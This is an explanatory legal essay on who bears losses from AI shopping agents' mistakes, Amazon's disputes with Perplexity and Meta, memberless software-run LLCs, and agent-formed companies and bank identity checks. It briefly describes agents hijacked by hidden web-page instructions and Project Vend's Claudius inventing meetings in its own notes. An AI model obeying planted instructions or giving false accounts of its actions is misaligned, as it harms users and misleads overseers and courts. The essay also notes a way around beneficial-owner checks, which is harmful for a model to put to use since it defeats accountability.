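In an earlier example, a woman asked her AI agent for two printers and it bought 22, for $4,400. UETA's special right to undo a mistaken purchase does not help her, because her own agent made the mistake. If the shop refuses to take the printers back, she can turn to her card company or bank, or to the company that provided the agent.

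If she paid by credit card, the federal Truth in Lending Act gives her three possible arguments:

- **The charge was unauthorised.** Her liability would then be at most $50. But a charge is unauthorised only if someone other than the cardholder made it without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit from it. If the agent is a tool, she made the charge herself. If a court instead treated the agent's provider as the person using the card, the provider would probably have had apparent authority, because she supplied the card details for shopping.
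- **The bill contains an error.** She can dispute a charge in writing within 60 days of the statement if the goods never arrived or were not what the buyer and seller had agreed. But her agent ordered 22 printers, and 22 arrived.
- **The seller owes her money.** In some cases a cardholder can raise a claim against the seller as a defence against the card company. This works only if she has a good claim against the seller, and here she probably does not.

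She would win easily if the agent had ordered two printers and the shop had shipped and charged for 22. These rules protect cardholders against thieves and bad sellers, but they do little for someone whose own software made a bad purchase. Card networks have their own dispute procedures, but a seller that can show it delivered exactly what was ordered has a strong case there too.

Debit cards and bank transfers come under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation E. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. But if the customer gave someone a card, code or other means of access to the account, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary applies this exception even to a relative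 or co-worker who goes beyond what the customer allowed.

An AI agent that has the woman's bank login is in much the same position as that relative. She bears the loss whether the agent is a tool, which makes the transfer hers, or its provider counts as the person making the transfer, because she gave the provider access. To protect herself against the next order, she should tell the bank as well as switch off the agent.

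The case is harder when a criminal hijacks the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that it reads. If the criminal steals the customer's login and makes the transfer directly, the transfer is unauthorised, even if she was careless, and her loss is limited if she reports it quickly. But if the agent itself sends the money, using the login that she gave it, the bank can argue that the exception applies. She would reply that she gave access to a shopping agent, not to a thief. It is unclear who should win, and the answer could matter more to users than the rules on wrong orders, because they can often return a wrong order but can't expect a refund from a thief.

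The printer firm has even less protection. Regulation E covers only consumer accounts, and most of the credit-card dispute rules also exclude business purchases. The firm would have to rely on its agreements with its bank and card company.

The last party that might pay for a loss is the agent's provider. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that providers' terms disclaim responsibility for transactions between users and shops. It adds that a court might refuse to enforce a term that puts all the responsibility on the user, if the term is unfair enough to be unconscionable.

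Providers describe their responsibility for customers' data differently. In a letter to Perplexity about its Comet browser, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while "disclaiming any responsibility for data security". That is an opponent's summary, written a few days before Amazon sued. Meta says that its assistant Muse keeps such details in secure storage and "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Meta's design may make theft less likely, but it probably would not change the result under Regulation E, because a customer who stores a login for Muse to use has still given access to the account.

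Shops put responsibility on the customer too. Amazon's Conditions of Use include provisions for people who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. The shop could therefore hold the woman responsible for using an agent at all, while the agent's provider disclaims responsibility for what the agent bought. Her best option is probably the shop's ordinary returns policy.

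### Recording what the user authorised

The woman has a stronger case if she can prove that she asked for only two printers and that the shop could have known this. Several companies are developing protocols (shared technical rules) that let an agent show a shop what its user has allowed.

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. It uses "mandates", digitally signed records that nobody can alter without invalidating the signature. If the user is present, she signs the final basket. If she wants the agent to buy while she is away, she signs an instruction in advance that sets conditions the agent must follow, such as a maximum price.

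Suppose the woman had signed an instruction to buy two printers for no more than $500 in total, and the shop received it with an order for 22. The shop could hardly claim that it reasonably believed the agent had authority to buy 22, and it would have reason to know that the order was a mistake. The signed instruction could therefore shift the loss from her to the shop. That risk would give the shop a reason to have its system check each order against the buyer's signed instruction and reject any that do not match.

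If she had signed the final basket without noticing the 22, the record would help the shop instead. Someone who approves many baskets a week will probably stop reading them closely, but the signature looks the same whether or not she read the basket. An advance instruction may also be less reliable than it seems, because the agent may have written it. If she asked for "a couple of printers for the office" and the agent drafted a mandate for up to 22, her signature would prove only that she approved the agent's version of her request. If someone else had control of her phone, the record would also not show whether she was the one who signed.

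Providers can also keep logs of what an agent did, when and why. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that these logs could help a company show that the user had authorised the agent. The provider usually holds the logs, so a user who wants to prove she had not authorised it may have to request them from the company she is in dispute with.

An agent's own account of its reasons deserves less trust than a record of the messages it sent. During the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius claimed to have signed a contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the Simpsons in the television series. The next day it promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering products. Its internal notes then described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff, which never took place, at which it learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. A court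 that relied on notes like these would be misled, even if the provider had stored them securely.

### Amazon's attempts to keep agents out

A shop may try to keep AI agents out. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to Amazon's complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet on August 19, 2025, and Perplexity released a version that got around it within 24 hours. Amazon then contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sued in November.

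Amazon's strongest precedent was Facebook's 2016 win against Power Ventures. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit held that a website can withdraw an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords with that company. A company that keeps accessing the site after receiving a letter telling it to stop breaks the federal hacking law that Amazon was suing under.

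Judge Maxine Chesney applied similar reasoning in March 2026. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. She ordered Perplexity to stay out of password-protected areas and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

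The Ninth Circuit lifted the order in August because it concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was probably the one accessing Amazon. It did not decide whether a user's permission outweighs a shop's refusal. The judges worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals for shopping with an AI agent. But they wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does. In comments added to McCarthy's blog post on the ruling, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the blog's host, Eric Goldman, quotes a footnote that preserves Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service.

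Amazon asked the court to reconsider. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported the request, arguing that the ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator answers for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

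Amazon has since relied more on contract. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Users saw a message saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had agreed to. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. According to Constantin, Amazon says that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the judges. The alleged contradiction could matter a lot because the August ruling depended on the finding that those servers never contacted Amazon directly.

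The contract argument has worked before. LinkedIn could not use the hacking law to stop the company hiQ from collecting public profiles, but a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray. A contract claim against Perplexity is less direct if, as IAPP's article argues, Amazon's rules on agents are addressed to its customers and not to companies like Perplexity. Amazon could sue the customers, but suing people for buying from it would make little business sense. It would more likely close their accounts or argue that Perplexity wrongly induced them to break their agreements.

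Amazon's lawyers compare shopping agents to intruders, while its spokesperson compares them to food delivery apps and says these should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also objects for commercial reasons, complaining that agents bypass its personalised product pages and that Comet doesn't offer customers the option of adding items to an existing delivery. Amazon has its own agent, Buy For Me, which places orders with other merchants for Amazon's customers.

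Under the August ruling, a user's permission can be enough to keep an agent's developer from violating the hacking law, at least if the agent works through the user's own browser. The ruling does not require a shop to serve the agent. If Amazon accepts an agent's order anyway, the sale is probably valid. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity does not settle who pays if the order is wrong.

Whether agents identify themselves could still affect who bears that loss. If an agent looks like a human customer, the shop cannot check its mandate and has less reason to suspect that an order for 22 printers is a software error. Hiding that the buyer is an agent may get it past the shop's barriers, but it weakens the user's best argument for undoing a mistaken purchase.

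## The limited liability company with no members

In the disputes described so far, the software acted for an airline, a trading firm or a shopper. But a founder might set up a company run by software and then leave, so that the company owes its own debts but has no owner. Bayern (2014) argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that American law already allowed this.

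A limited liability company (LLC) is an American business form whose owners, called members, can arrange it largely as they like through a contract called the operating agreement. The liability shield protects members as it protects a corporation's shareholders.

In 1986 the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen had already imagined a company without owners, a corporation that bought back all its own shares and stayed in business. Bayern combined that idea with bitcoin, which lets a program receive and spend money without a bank account. One example is a network of vending machines whose software pays people to install and restock them. The machines might charge less because no owner would expect a profit. An LLC can own a vending machine and sue a supplier, which software that merely controls bitcoins cannot do.

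### The four steps

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives the procedure:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property that the program needs.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

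If a founder did this with the printer agent, the agent's decision to order printers would count as the company's decision, much as a vote of the members does in an ordinary LLC. The program would still not be a legal person. In a later book, Bayern (2021) writes that the technique works regardless of the software's "intelligence". It requires only a program whose output a court can verify.

The first and third steps are routine, although lawyers once regarded even the one-owner company as a loophole. Scholz has questioned the second, arguing that a contract that defers to an algorithm may be too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that a founder can make this one as precise as necessary. Businesses already pay their owners according to formulas that software calculates.

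The fourth step is the controversial one. It also makes the company independent, because a founder who remained the only member could normally rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the company's money.

### The ninety-day rule

More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model act, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act of 2006. Under section 701(a)(3), an LLC dissolves upon "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company ...". On its face, this would dissolve the printer company about three months after its founder left.

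Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule. Section 110(c) of the act lists the provisions that an operating agreement cannot change. The list includes a member's right to ask a court to dissolve the company for fraud, oppression or illegality, but not the ninety-day rule. The founder could therefore write in the agreement that the company continues indefinitely without members.

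In 2014 Bayern conceded that the omission might be an oversight, though that now seems less likely. The Uniform Law Commission revised the act in 2013, and Bayern points to an official comment that describes the section on dissolution as default rules, except for the paragraphs on dissolution by a court or by the state. A default rule applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise.

New York's statute has a similar rule with a longer period. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, quotes its wording, "one hundred eighty days or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. This is weaker support than it seems, because the period is there to give the last member's legal representative time to agree to continue the company and to bring in a new member. An operating agreement that set the period at a thousand years would fit the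 wording but hardly serve that purpose.

The technique would not work in every state. Delaware, for instance, requires an LLC to have at least one member. But a founder needs only one state that allows it. American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal governance, so a company that is valid in its home state could probably do business in the others too.

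### Two companies that own each other

Bayern offers an alternative for anyone who thinks an LLC must have a member. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that puts a program in charge. A then admits B as a member, B admits A, and the founder withdraws from both. Each LLC is now the other's only member, so no human owns either.

Corporate law has long dealt with a similar arrangement. If one Delaware corporation controls another, the second cannot vote its shares in the first, because the first corporation's board could use those votes to keep itself in power. LLC statutes typically have no such rule. The scheme would work even if they did, because the program makes the decisions and neither company ever needs to vote.

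The founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. In one of Bayern's examples, an LLC has 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and each paid a small sum to join. Any new decision needs the agreement of 990 members, and 20 have promised to vote no every time, so the members could never overrule the program.

These variants are harder to challenge than the memberless LLC because they do not depend on the ninety-day rule. They also make it hard to decide what a ban should cover. Bayern asks whether a company with no members differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. The difference may matter little to a creditor, but a court could at least question the second company's members.

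### Do the statutes allow it?

The lawyer Matthew Scherer thinks that courts would not accept a memberless LLC. Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, is one of several pieces in which Scherer has disputed Bayern's reading, and Bayern answers them in detail. They disagree mainly about four things:

- **The definition of an LLC.** New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so Scherer argues that a company without members is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute expressly deals with LLCs that have lost their members.
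- **Who manages it.** Scherer reads the uniform act as requiring either members or managers to run an LLC. Bayern answers that the act defines a member-managed LLC simply as one that is not manager-managed. Every LLC is therefore one or the other, even if nobody is managing it.
- **Pronouns.** New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which Scherer takes as a sign that the legislature expected humans to be in control. Bayern points out that companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.
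- **Absurdity.** Scherer thinks that courts would reject the result as absurd whatever the wording allowed.

Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions. Under the Uniform Law Commission's own drafting rules, definitions should not contain substantive provisions. Several statutes also expressly allow an LLC to begin without members, and Virginia's sets no default time limit for finding a member. Lawyers use these provisions to create "shelf" LLCs, which they register in advance and keep until a client needs a company.

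Shelf companies show that a company can exist without members, but they are meant to have an owner eventually. The ninety-day period similarly gives a family time to decide what to do with a business after its last member dies. Both cases differ considerably from a company that is meant never to have an owner again. Bayern's reading fits the text of the uniform act well, but a judge who gives weight to the drafters' purpose could reasonably reject it.

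Bayern adds that dissolution would not end the company at once. (Scherer had cited a 1934 New York ruling that dissolution extinguishes a company, but the state's highest court reversed it the following year.) A dissolved LLC first has to wind up, which means selling its assets, paying its debts and settling its lawsuits. This can take years, and non-members can manage it. Winding up would not help the founder much, because a company in that phase is not supposed to place new orders for printers.

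No memberless LLC run by software is publicly known to exist, and no reported American ruling appears to settle whether one could. Someone may have created one quietly, because founders do not have to file the operating agreement with the state. The founders would still have trouble opening an account at any bank that must identify the people behind its customers.

### Who could challenge it, and when?

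Bayern's best reply is about procedure. Suppose an LLC run by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out that a robot controls the LLC, and the seller or the neighbours go to court.

It is unclear what anyone who objected could ask for. The seller received the full price and can hardly expect to get the house back and keep the money. The neighbours have lost nothing. The state could seize and sell the house, but it would need a reason. A company that sells online storage might have made millions of purchases and sales by the time anyone objected, most of them with satisfied customers.

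This makes an early challenge unlikely. An unpaid seller does have a loss and an undoubted right to sue, but it would be suing for the money and would gain little by proving that the company should not exist. The state that registered the company has more reason to challenge its existence. Bayern accepts that the state could try to dissolve a memberless LLC, as it can any other LLC.

In 2014 Bayern suggested that states openly allow companies like this if each one paid an annual fee, provided a digital way of receiving court papers, and satisfied any judgment against it as a condition of staying in business. The last condition would give a program designed to keep operating an incentive to pay its debts, but it would not deter one designed to make a single large profit and disappear.

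### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepts that the technique works and finds this alarming. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) argues that companies with no human controllers would have their greatest advantage in crime, since they would be "harder to catch and impossible to punish". Such a company would have no body to imprison and no need to fear death, and it could copy itself and sacrifice a copy when useful. LoPucki's most lurid example is an anonymous LLC that matches assassins with customers and launders its fees through layers of other companies.

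LoPucki also doubts that any government could stop this alone. Most American states let people form companies without disclosing who controls them, so officials could not tell which companies had no human in charge. A company that disliked a new rule could quickly move its registration to another state or country. States also earn fees from registering companies, and LoPucki thinks competition for those fees pushes them towards no meaningful regulation.

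Bayern calls this reaction "honest horror" and answers part of it, but leaves the overall benefits and dangers for another time. People already abuse ordinary LLCs, for instance to hide who owns expensive apartments, and nobody concludes that LLC statutes are absurd. Bayern argues that the law should punish the abuse, whoever or whatever runs the company. A criminal could also already give a program control of a company by naming a false member.

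That last point weakens the case for a ban more than it weakens LoPucki's worry. The police can still arrest a criminal who names a false member, and fear of arrest may make the criminal behave better. A founder who has left may not know what the company is now doing. Prosecutors might be able to charge the founder over how the program was designed, but that becomes harder the longer the program has been running and changing its own plans.

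Daniel Gervais and John Nay reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same technique in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, published in *Science* in 2023. They argue that putting AI systems inside companies would make the systems safer, because a company gives people a definite target for legal action. They also want researchers to train AI agents to follow the law and to build other agents that check an organisation's compliance.

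According to an outline on the website Jotup, which appears to summarise the paper, businesses commonly require one another to carry liability insurance. An AI system that had to keep its company insured would then have an incentive to learn and obey the law. This seems sensible for a delivery drone that might injure someone. Insurance is less useful for unpaid bills, because ordinary liability policies cover injuries and property damage, not the price of printers that the company ordered and cannot afford.

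### Printers for a company with $5,000

Suppose the printer agent runs a memberless LLC that buys and resells office equipment. The company has $5,000 and no other assets. The agent plans to order 100 printers at $200 each and pay for them out of sales, but it orders 1,000 by mistake. The seller ships them on credit.

The contract probably binds the LLC, which used the agent to place the order, so the LLC would owe $200,000. With no humans at the company, nobody is likely to argue that the order was a mistake unless the agent hires a lawyer. If the seller sues and the company doesn't respond, the court can enter a default judgment, which lets the seller win without a trial.

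What the seller recovers depends mostly on the printers:

- If they are still in the company's warehouse, the seller can probably take them back. American sales law generally allows this when an insolvent buyer received the goods on credit and the seller demands them within ten days of delivery. The seller then usually has no further claim for the price.
- If the seller misses that deadline, it can have them sold to satisfy its judgment. At $120 each they would bring in $120,000. With the company's $5,000, the seller would be $75,000 short.
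- If the agent has already resold the printers and spent the proceeds, the seller gets at most $5,000, or 2.5 percent of its bill. It may have to share even that with other creditors.

On these figures, the seller could recover no more from an LLC with one human member, because the liability shield would protect that member's savings. But a human member can make the money easier to collect. If the $5,000 is in cryptocurrency, a judge can order the member to hand over the digital key and jail them for refusing. In the memberless company, perhaps only the program has the key. Bayern suggests that a court could seize the computer running the program and take the keys from it, but this would work only if somebody could find the computer.

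Courts also sometimes ignore the liability shield and make a human member pay the company's debts, for instance when the member treated the company's money as their own. The founder of a memberless LLC is no longer a member, so the seller would have to show that the founder misused the company before leaving. If the founder withdrew $50,000 when leaving and this left the company unable to pay its debts, creditors could probably recover some of that money.

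The seller could also sue the founder for designing the program carelessly. Bayern stresses that an LLC does not excuse anyone from liability for their own torts, meaning wrongs such as negligence. If a delivery drone hit someone's car, the driver could use this argument. The printer seller has a harder case, because American courts are often reluctant to let a business use negligence law to recover a purely financial loss from a bad contract.

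Suppliers can protect themselves more easily before the sale. If the seller had demanded payment in advance, the company could have bought only 25 printers. Sellers often ask the owner of a small company to guarantee its debts personally, but this company has no owner. An honest memberless company would therefore probably have to pay cash for most things, at least until it built a record of paying its bills.

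The developer risks little under this arrangement. If the developer is also the founder, it gives up a member's profits, but it could collect much of the revenue by licensing the program to the company for a fee. Nobody inside the company can stop the agent from ordering another 1,000 printers, and the seller's best protection is to refuse the order.

### Germany, Switzerland and Britain

Whether the same thing is possible outside the United States depends largely on who the law requires to run a company. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, examines three European countries and finds that it is harder in all of them.

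German lawyers have debated companies without members since 1915. A German limited company, or GmbH, can lose its last member by accident, for instance if it inherits its own shares. The prevailing view is that the company can then exist for a transitional period before it dissolves. One argument against a permanent memberless company is that nobody would be left to make its decisions. Bayern and colleagues note that this argument is much weaker when software can make them. A more serious obstacle is that German law requires a GmbH's directors to be human.

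In Switzerland a corporation cannot own all of its own shares, and circular ownership through a subsidiary does not get around the rule. A Swiss foundation never has members, but its board of trustees must be made up of humans, normally at least three, and a government authority supervises it permanently. A human director of a Swiss company could let software make the decisions in practice, but might then be liable for them as if the director had made them.

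A British company must have at least one human director. A limited liability partnership (LLP) has no board, and its members can be companies. Two companies could therefore form an LLP and agree to adopt a program's decisions as the partnership's own. Bayern and colleagues think this would probably work.

They are less confident about a British LLP with no members. The law requires two, and a member who knowingly carries on alone for more than six months can become personally liable for the LLP's debts. If both members left at the same moment, that rule would apply to nobody. But nobody could sign the LLP's accounts either, so the registrar might eventually strike it off. A creditor could ask a court to wind it up much sooner. It is therefore clear who can challenge such an entity in Britain, but the printer seller would still find only about £5,000 in it.

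These findings are in tension with LoPucki's claim that algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of most kinds of legal entity in most countries. In Germany and Switzerland, and for British companies, at least one human has to hold office. That human might do whatever the software recommends, but a court could still identify a person to summon.

### Laws for companies run by code

Some legislatures have passed laws to allow companies run partly by software. Under an early Vermont law, an LLC "may provide for its governance, in whole or in part, through blockchain technology". A blockchain is a record that many computers keep together. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, reports that several states had changed their business law to accommodate companies operated entirely through code.

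Wyoming's 2021 law is the best known. It covers decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that run a project or manage a pool of money through programs on a blockchain. Participants usually hold digital tokens that give them votes. The law let a DAO register as an LLC and choose to be "algorithmically managed", provided somebody could still update the underlying program. The DAO needed at least one member, and it would dissolve if it approved no proposals and took no actions for a year.

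In 2022 Wyoming amended the law to remove the option of purely algorithmic management. The members now manage the company, either alone or together with the program. In 2024 the state added a separate form for nonprofit DAOs, which must have at least 100 members. A founder who wanted a memberless LLC in Wyoming would have to rely on the state's ordinary LLC statute, as Bayern's technique always has.

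Argentina may go further. In May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 general companies law. According to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026), the bill would let AI agents or robots run a new kind of company that could sign contracts and own assets, with or without human shareholders.

Even so, the bill keeps several humans involved. The version modelled on a DAO needs a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a human compliance officer where the rules against money laundering apply. It also needs a human promoter, who sets the company up and has unlimited liability for its obligations at that stage. That liability would not help the printer seller much, because it ends once the company is properly registered.

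The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing an accountable human creates the gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei replied in Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that if AI-run companies are riskier, people have even more need to know which assets they can claim. He would prefer a company with a "net worth" to "no protection at all".

That is a fair point when the comparison is with software that has no company around it. But it holds only if the company has a meaningful net worth, and our printer company has $5,000. Milei also suggests that AI companies may be more cautious than human executives, citing Harari's own description of bankruptcy as a kind of death for them. That depends on how people build them, because an agent with no goal beyond this month's sales has no reason to avoid bankruptcy next month.

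The bill stalled for a time, but the Senate's governing bloc revived the committee debate in August 2026 (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). A separate proposal in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also allow automated companies, but with human responsibility and identification of their real owners.

### Code without a company

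Many groups have run businesses through code without registering a company. Rodrigues (2018) describes how The DAO, an early example from 2016, fitted uneasily into existing organisational law. American courts have since begun to apply very old rules to such groups, which leaves participants much worse off than an LLC would.

In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, sued Ooki DAO for running an unlicensed trading platform for cryptocurrency. The platform's founders had first run it through an LLC, then handed control to the token holders. William Orrick, a federal judge in California, held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group that people can sue even though nobody has registered it. He let the regulator deliver the court papers through a help box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO,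 so in June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment with a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the DAO's website to shut down.

That judgment was against the group, and Orrick did not order individual token holders to pay it. A private lawsuit over the same platform, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, was a greater threat to them. Users who lost money sued after a hacker stole about $55 million through the platform. In March 2023 another federal court in California held that the users had plausibly alleged that the token holders were partners in a general partnership. People can form such a partnership unintentionally by running a business together for profit, and each partner can owe all of its debts.

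In a third California ruling, *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (November 2024), the court again found it plausible that a DAO was a general partnership. It let the claim proceed against three investment firms that had allegedly helped govern the DAO, but dismissed a fourth because the plaintiff had not alleged enough involvement. Both partnership rulings came early in their cases, and they let claims proceed without ordering anyone to pay.

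Suppose three friends launch the printer agent to buy and resell equipment, share the profits and never form a company. The agent orders 1,000 printers for $200,000, but the business has only $5,000. The friends are probably partners, so the seller can pursue any one of them for the full $200,000, even one who only contributed money and voted on a few proposals. If they had formed an LLC, they would normally have lost only what they had invested.

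Bayern worried in 2014 that a selfish developer would have little reason to use an LLC, because it does not protect people from liability for their own negligence. But an LLC can greatly limit their liability for contracts. Here it reduces the friends' exposure from $200,000 to $5,000, and the seller bears the difference.

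## Manfred's company and the bank's identity checks

On May 1, 2026, ClawBank, a project that sells financial tools for AI agents, announced on X that its agent Manfred had formed a company. According to JBizNews, the post cited an Ohio registration for Aineko LLC and claimed that Manfred had acted without direct instruction. *The Protocol*, a newsletter from the cryptocurrency news outlet CoinDesk, reported that Manfred also had a tax number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), an insured American bank account and a crypto wallet (Nijkerk, 2026). Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, said that as far as ClawBank knew, no AI agent had done this before.

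If the announcement is accurate, Aineko LLC is the party to any contract that Manfred makes for it, as any other LLC would be. Software cannot own a company or anything else, so Claw Times, a site that covers AI agents, is wrong to say that the company belongs to the agent. The LLC either has an owner whom the public accounts do not identify or has no owner.

### The people behind Manfred

The published accounts disagree about what humans signed. *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a post by the blockchain services company BlockEden.xyz, says no human signed the founding documents. Claw Times says the law required a human to co-sign the filing. Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* says Conder signed as the LLC's guarantor and would have to pay if the LLC defaulted, but it cites no document. Even a real guarantee might not help someone who sold printers to Aineko, because a guarantee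 normally protects only the creditor who received it.

The order of events is unclear too. JBizNews reports that Manfred's manifesto mentioned a bank account before Aineko LLC was registered in Ohio. If so, the account must have belonged to someone else, because the company did not exist yet.

The Ohio filing would not settle who owns the company, because an Ohio LLC has to name an agent who can receive court papers but does not have to list its members. Getting a tax number or opening a bank account, however, normally requires a person's name. According to Zipp, a cryptocurrency news site, ClawBank uses outside companies to open accounts and carry out compliance checks. One of those companies or its partner bank presumably has a name on file. The most likely name is Conder's, but this is a guess. BlockEden.xyz quotes ClawBank as saying that ownership and tax rules were "still applying where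 required".

In June, ClawBank announced that two of its incorporated agents had signed a contract with each other for a logo. *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents* reports that both companies were in Ohio and that a program would release the payment once the work met an agreed milestone. The agents negotiated the price and deadline, but Conder had given them the goal to "find another legal entity, and buy or sell something", according to Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian contract*. The parties were the two companies. If the same person owned both, the deal is weak evidence of what would happen in a real dispute, since that person would have had no reason to sue.

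### Meow's version

Meow, a San Francisco startup, is much clearer about who is behind the agent. It launched banking for AI agents in April 2026 and added company formation on May 28. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) describes how a user can ask an agent such as Claude to form an LLC, open an account for it, issue a card and send the first invoice in one conversation.

The agent asks the user what kind of company to form, in which state, under what name, and who its beneficial owner is, meaning a human who ultimately owns or controls the company. The user then has to prove their identity. According to Meow's *The One-Prompt Business*, the agent only sends a link to Plaid, an identity-verification company, and the human completes the check. Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* leaves out the user's step and lists identity checks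 among the things an agent can complete from a single prompt.

By default, Meow's agents cannot move money on their own. The user decides whether to allow bank transfers and sets limits per day and per payment. If a firm had capped its printer agent at $20,000 a day, the cap would have stopped a $200,000 payment, but not an order on credit.

Meow also recommends giving each agent its own company. *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* (Crawford, 2026) describes a structure in which a parent company owns all the LLCs and collects their revenue, and a lawsuit over one agent's mistake normally reaches only the money in that agent's LLC. So an operator can pass every identity check and still leave the printer seller with a claim against a nearly empty company.

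### Three identity checks

A new American company faces three identity checks before it can open a bank account. BlockEden.xyz points out that "there is no Manfred passport", but only some of the checks require a passport.

A company first applies to the IRS for an Employer Identification Number (EIN) on Form SS-4, which asks for a "responsible party". Unless the applicant is a government body, this must be a human who controls the company or its assets, and the form asks for that person's own taxpayer number. Software can fill in the form, but a person must sign it under penalty of perjury. The company must also tell the IRS within 60 days if its responsible party changes. The IRS issues only one EIN per responsible party per day. BlockEden.xyz predicted that the number of companies formed by agents might reach a thousand within a year, but one person acting as responsible party for all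 of them would need almost three years to get their EINs.

The excitement about Manfred overstates what an EIN proves. An EIN identifies a taxpayer. Getting one does not create a company, since the state does that, and it does not mean the IRS has approved of how the company is run.

The bank then applies its customer identification programme. The customer is the LLC, so the bank collects the LLC's name, address and EIN and verifies that the company exists, for instance from its registration documents. Manfred does not need a passport, because federal rules define a customer as a person who opens an account, and an AI agent is not a legal person.

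The third check, the beneficial-owner rule, looks for the humans behind the company. The bank must identify:

- **Owners:** each individual who directly or indirectly owns 25 percent or more of the equity.
- **A person in control:** one individual with significant responsibility for managing or directing the company, such as a chief executive or a managing member.

Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC* gives the example of three founders who own 40, 35 and 25 percent of an LLC, all of whom the bank has to identify. If a parent company owns the LLC, the bank identifies the parent's human owners. The same individual can count as both an owner and the person in control, as happens when someone sets up a one-member LLC for an agent.

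Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in March 2026 that AI agents could not open bank accounts because they fail these checks, according to Rentier Digital. Manfred's account followed less than two months later, but it reportedly belongs to an LLC, and the person who satisfied the third check was almost certainly human. Armstrong was right that agents cannot open accounts themselves, though ClawBank found that a company that identifies a human to the bank can let an agent use its account.

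### A company with nobody to name

Suppose the founder of an LLC withdraws, leaving the company with no members and the printer agent in charge. The company then tries to open a bank account.

Manfred's company meets the ownership part of the rule. Nobody owns 25 percent of it, so it has no owners to list, which the rule allows. The same is true of an ordinary company with five equal owners. Bayern's variants also meet this part of the rule. Two LLCs that own each other have no human owner, and each member of an LLC with 1,000 equal members owns a tenth of one percent.

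The company cannot meet the second part of the rule with only a program in charge, because that part requires an individual in control even when there are no owners, and a program is not an individual. The company could appoint a human manager and still have no owners, but the manager would need real authority to direct it, and so could overrule the program.

The founder might do better to open the account before leaving, while they are still the only member and can truthfully give their own name at every step. The beneficial-owner rule does not require banks to monitor continuously for changes, so the account might stay open long after the founder withdraws.

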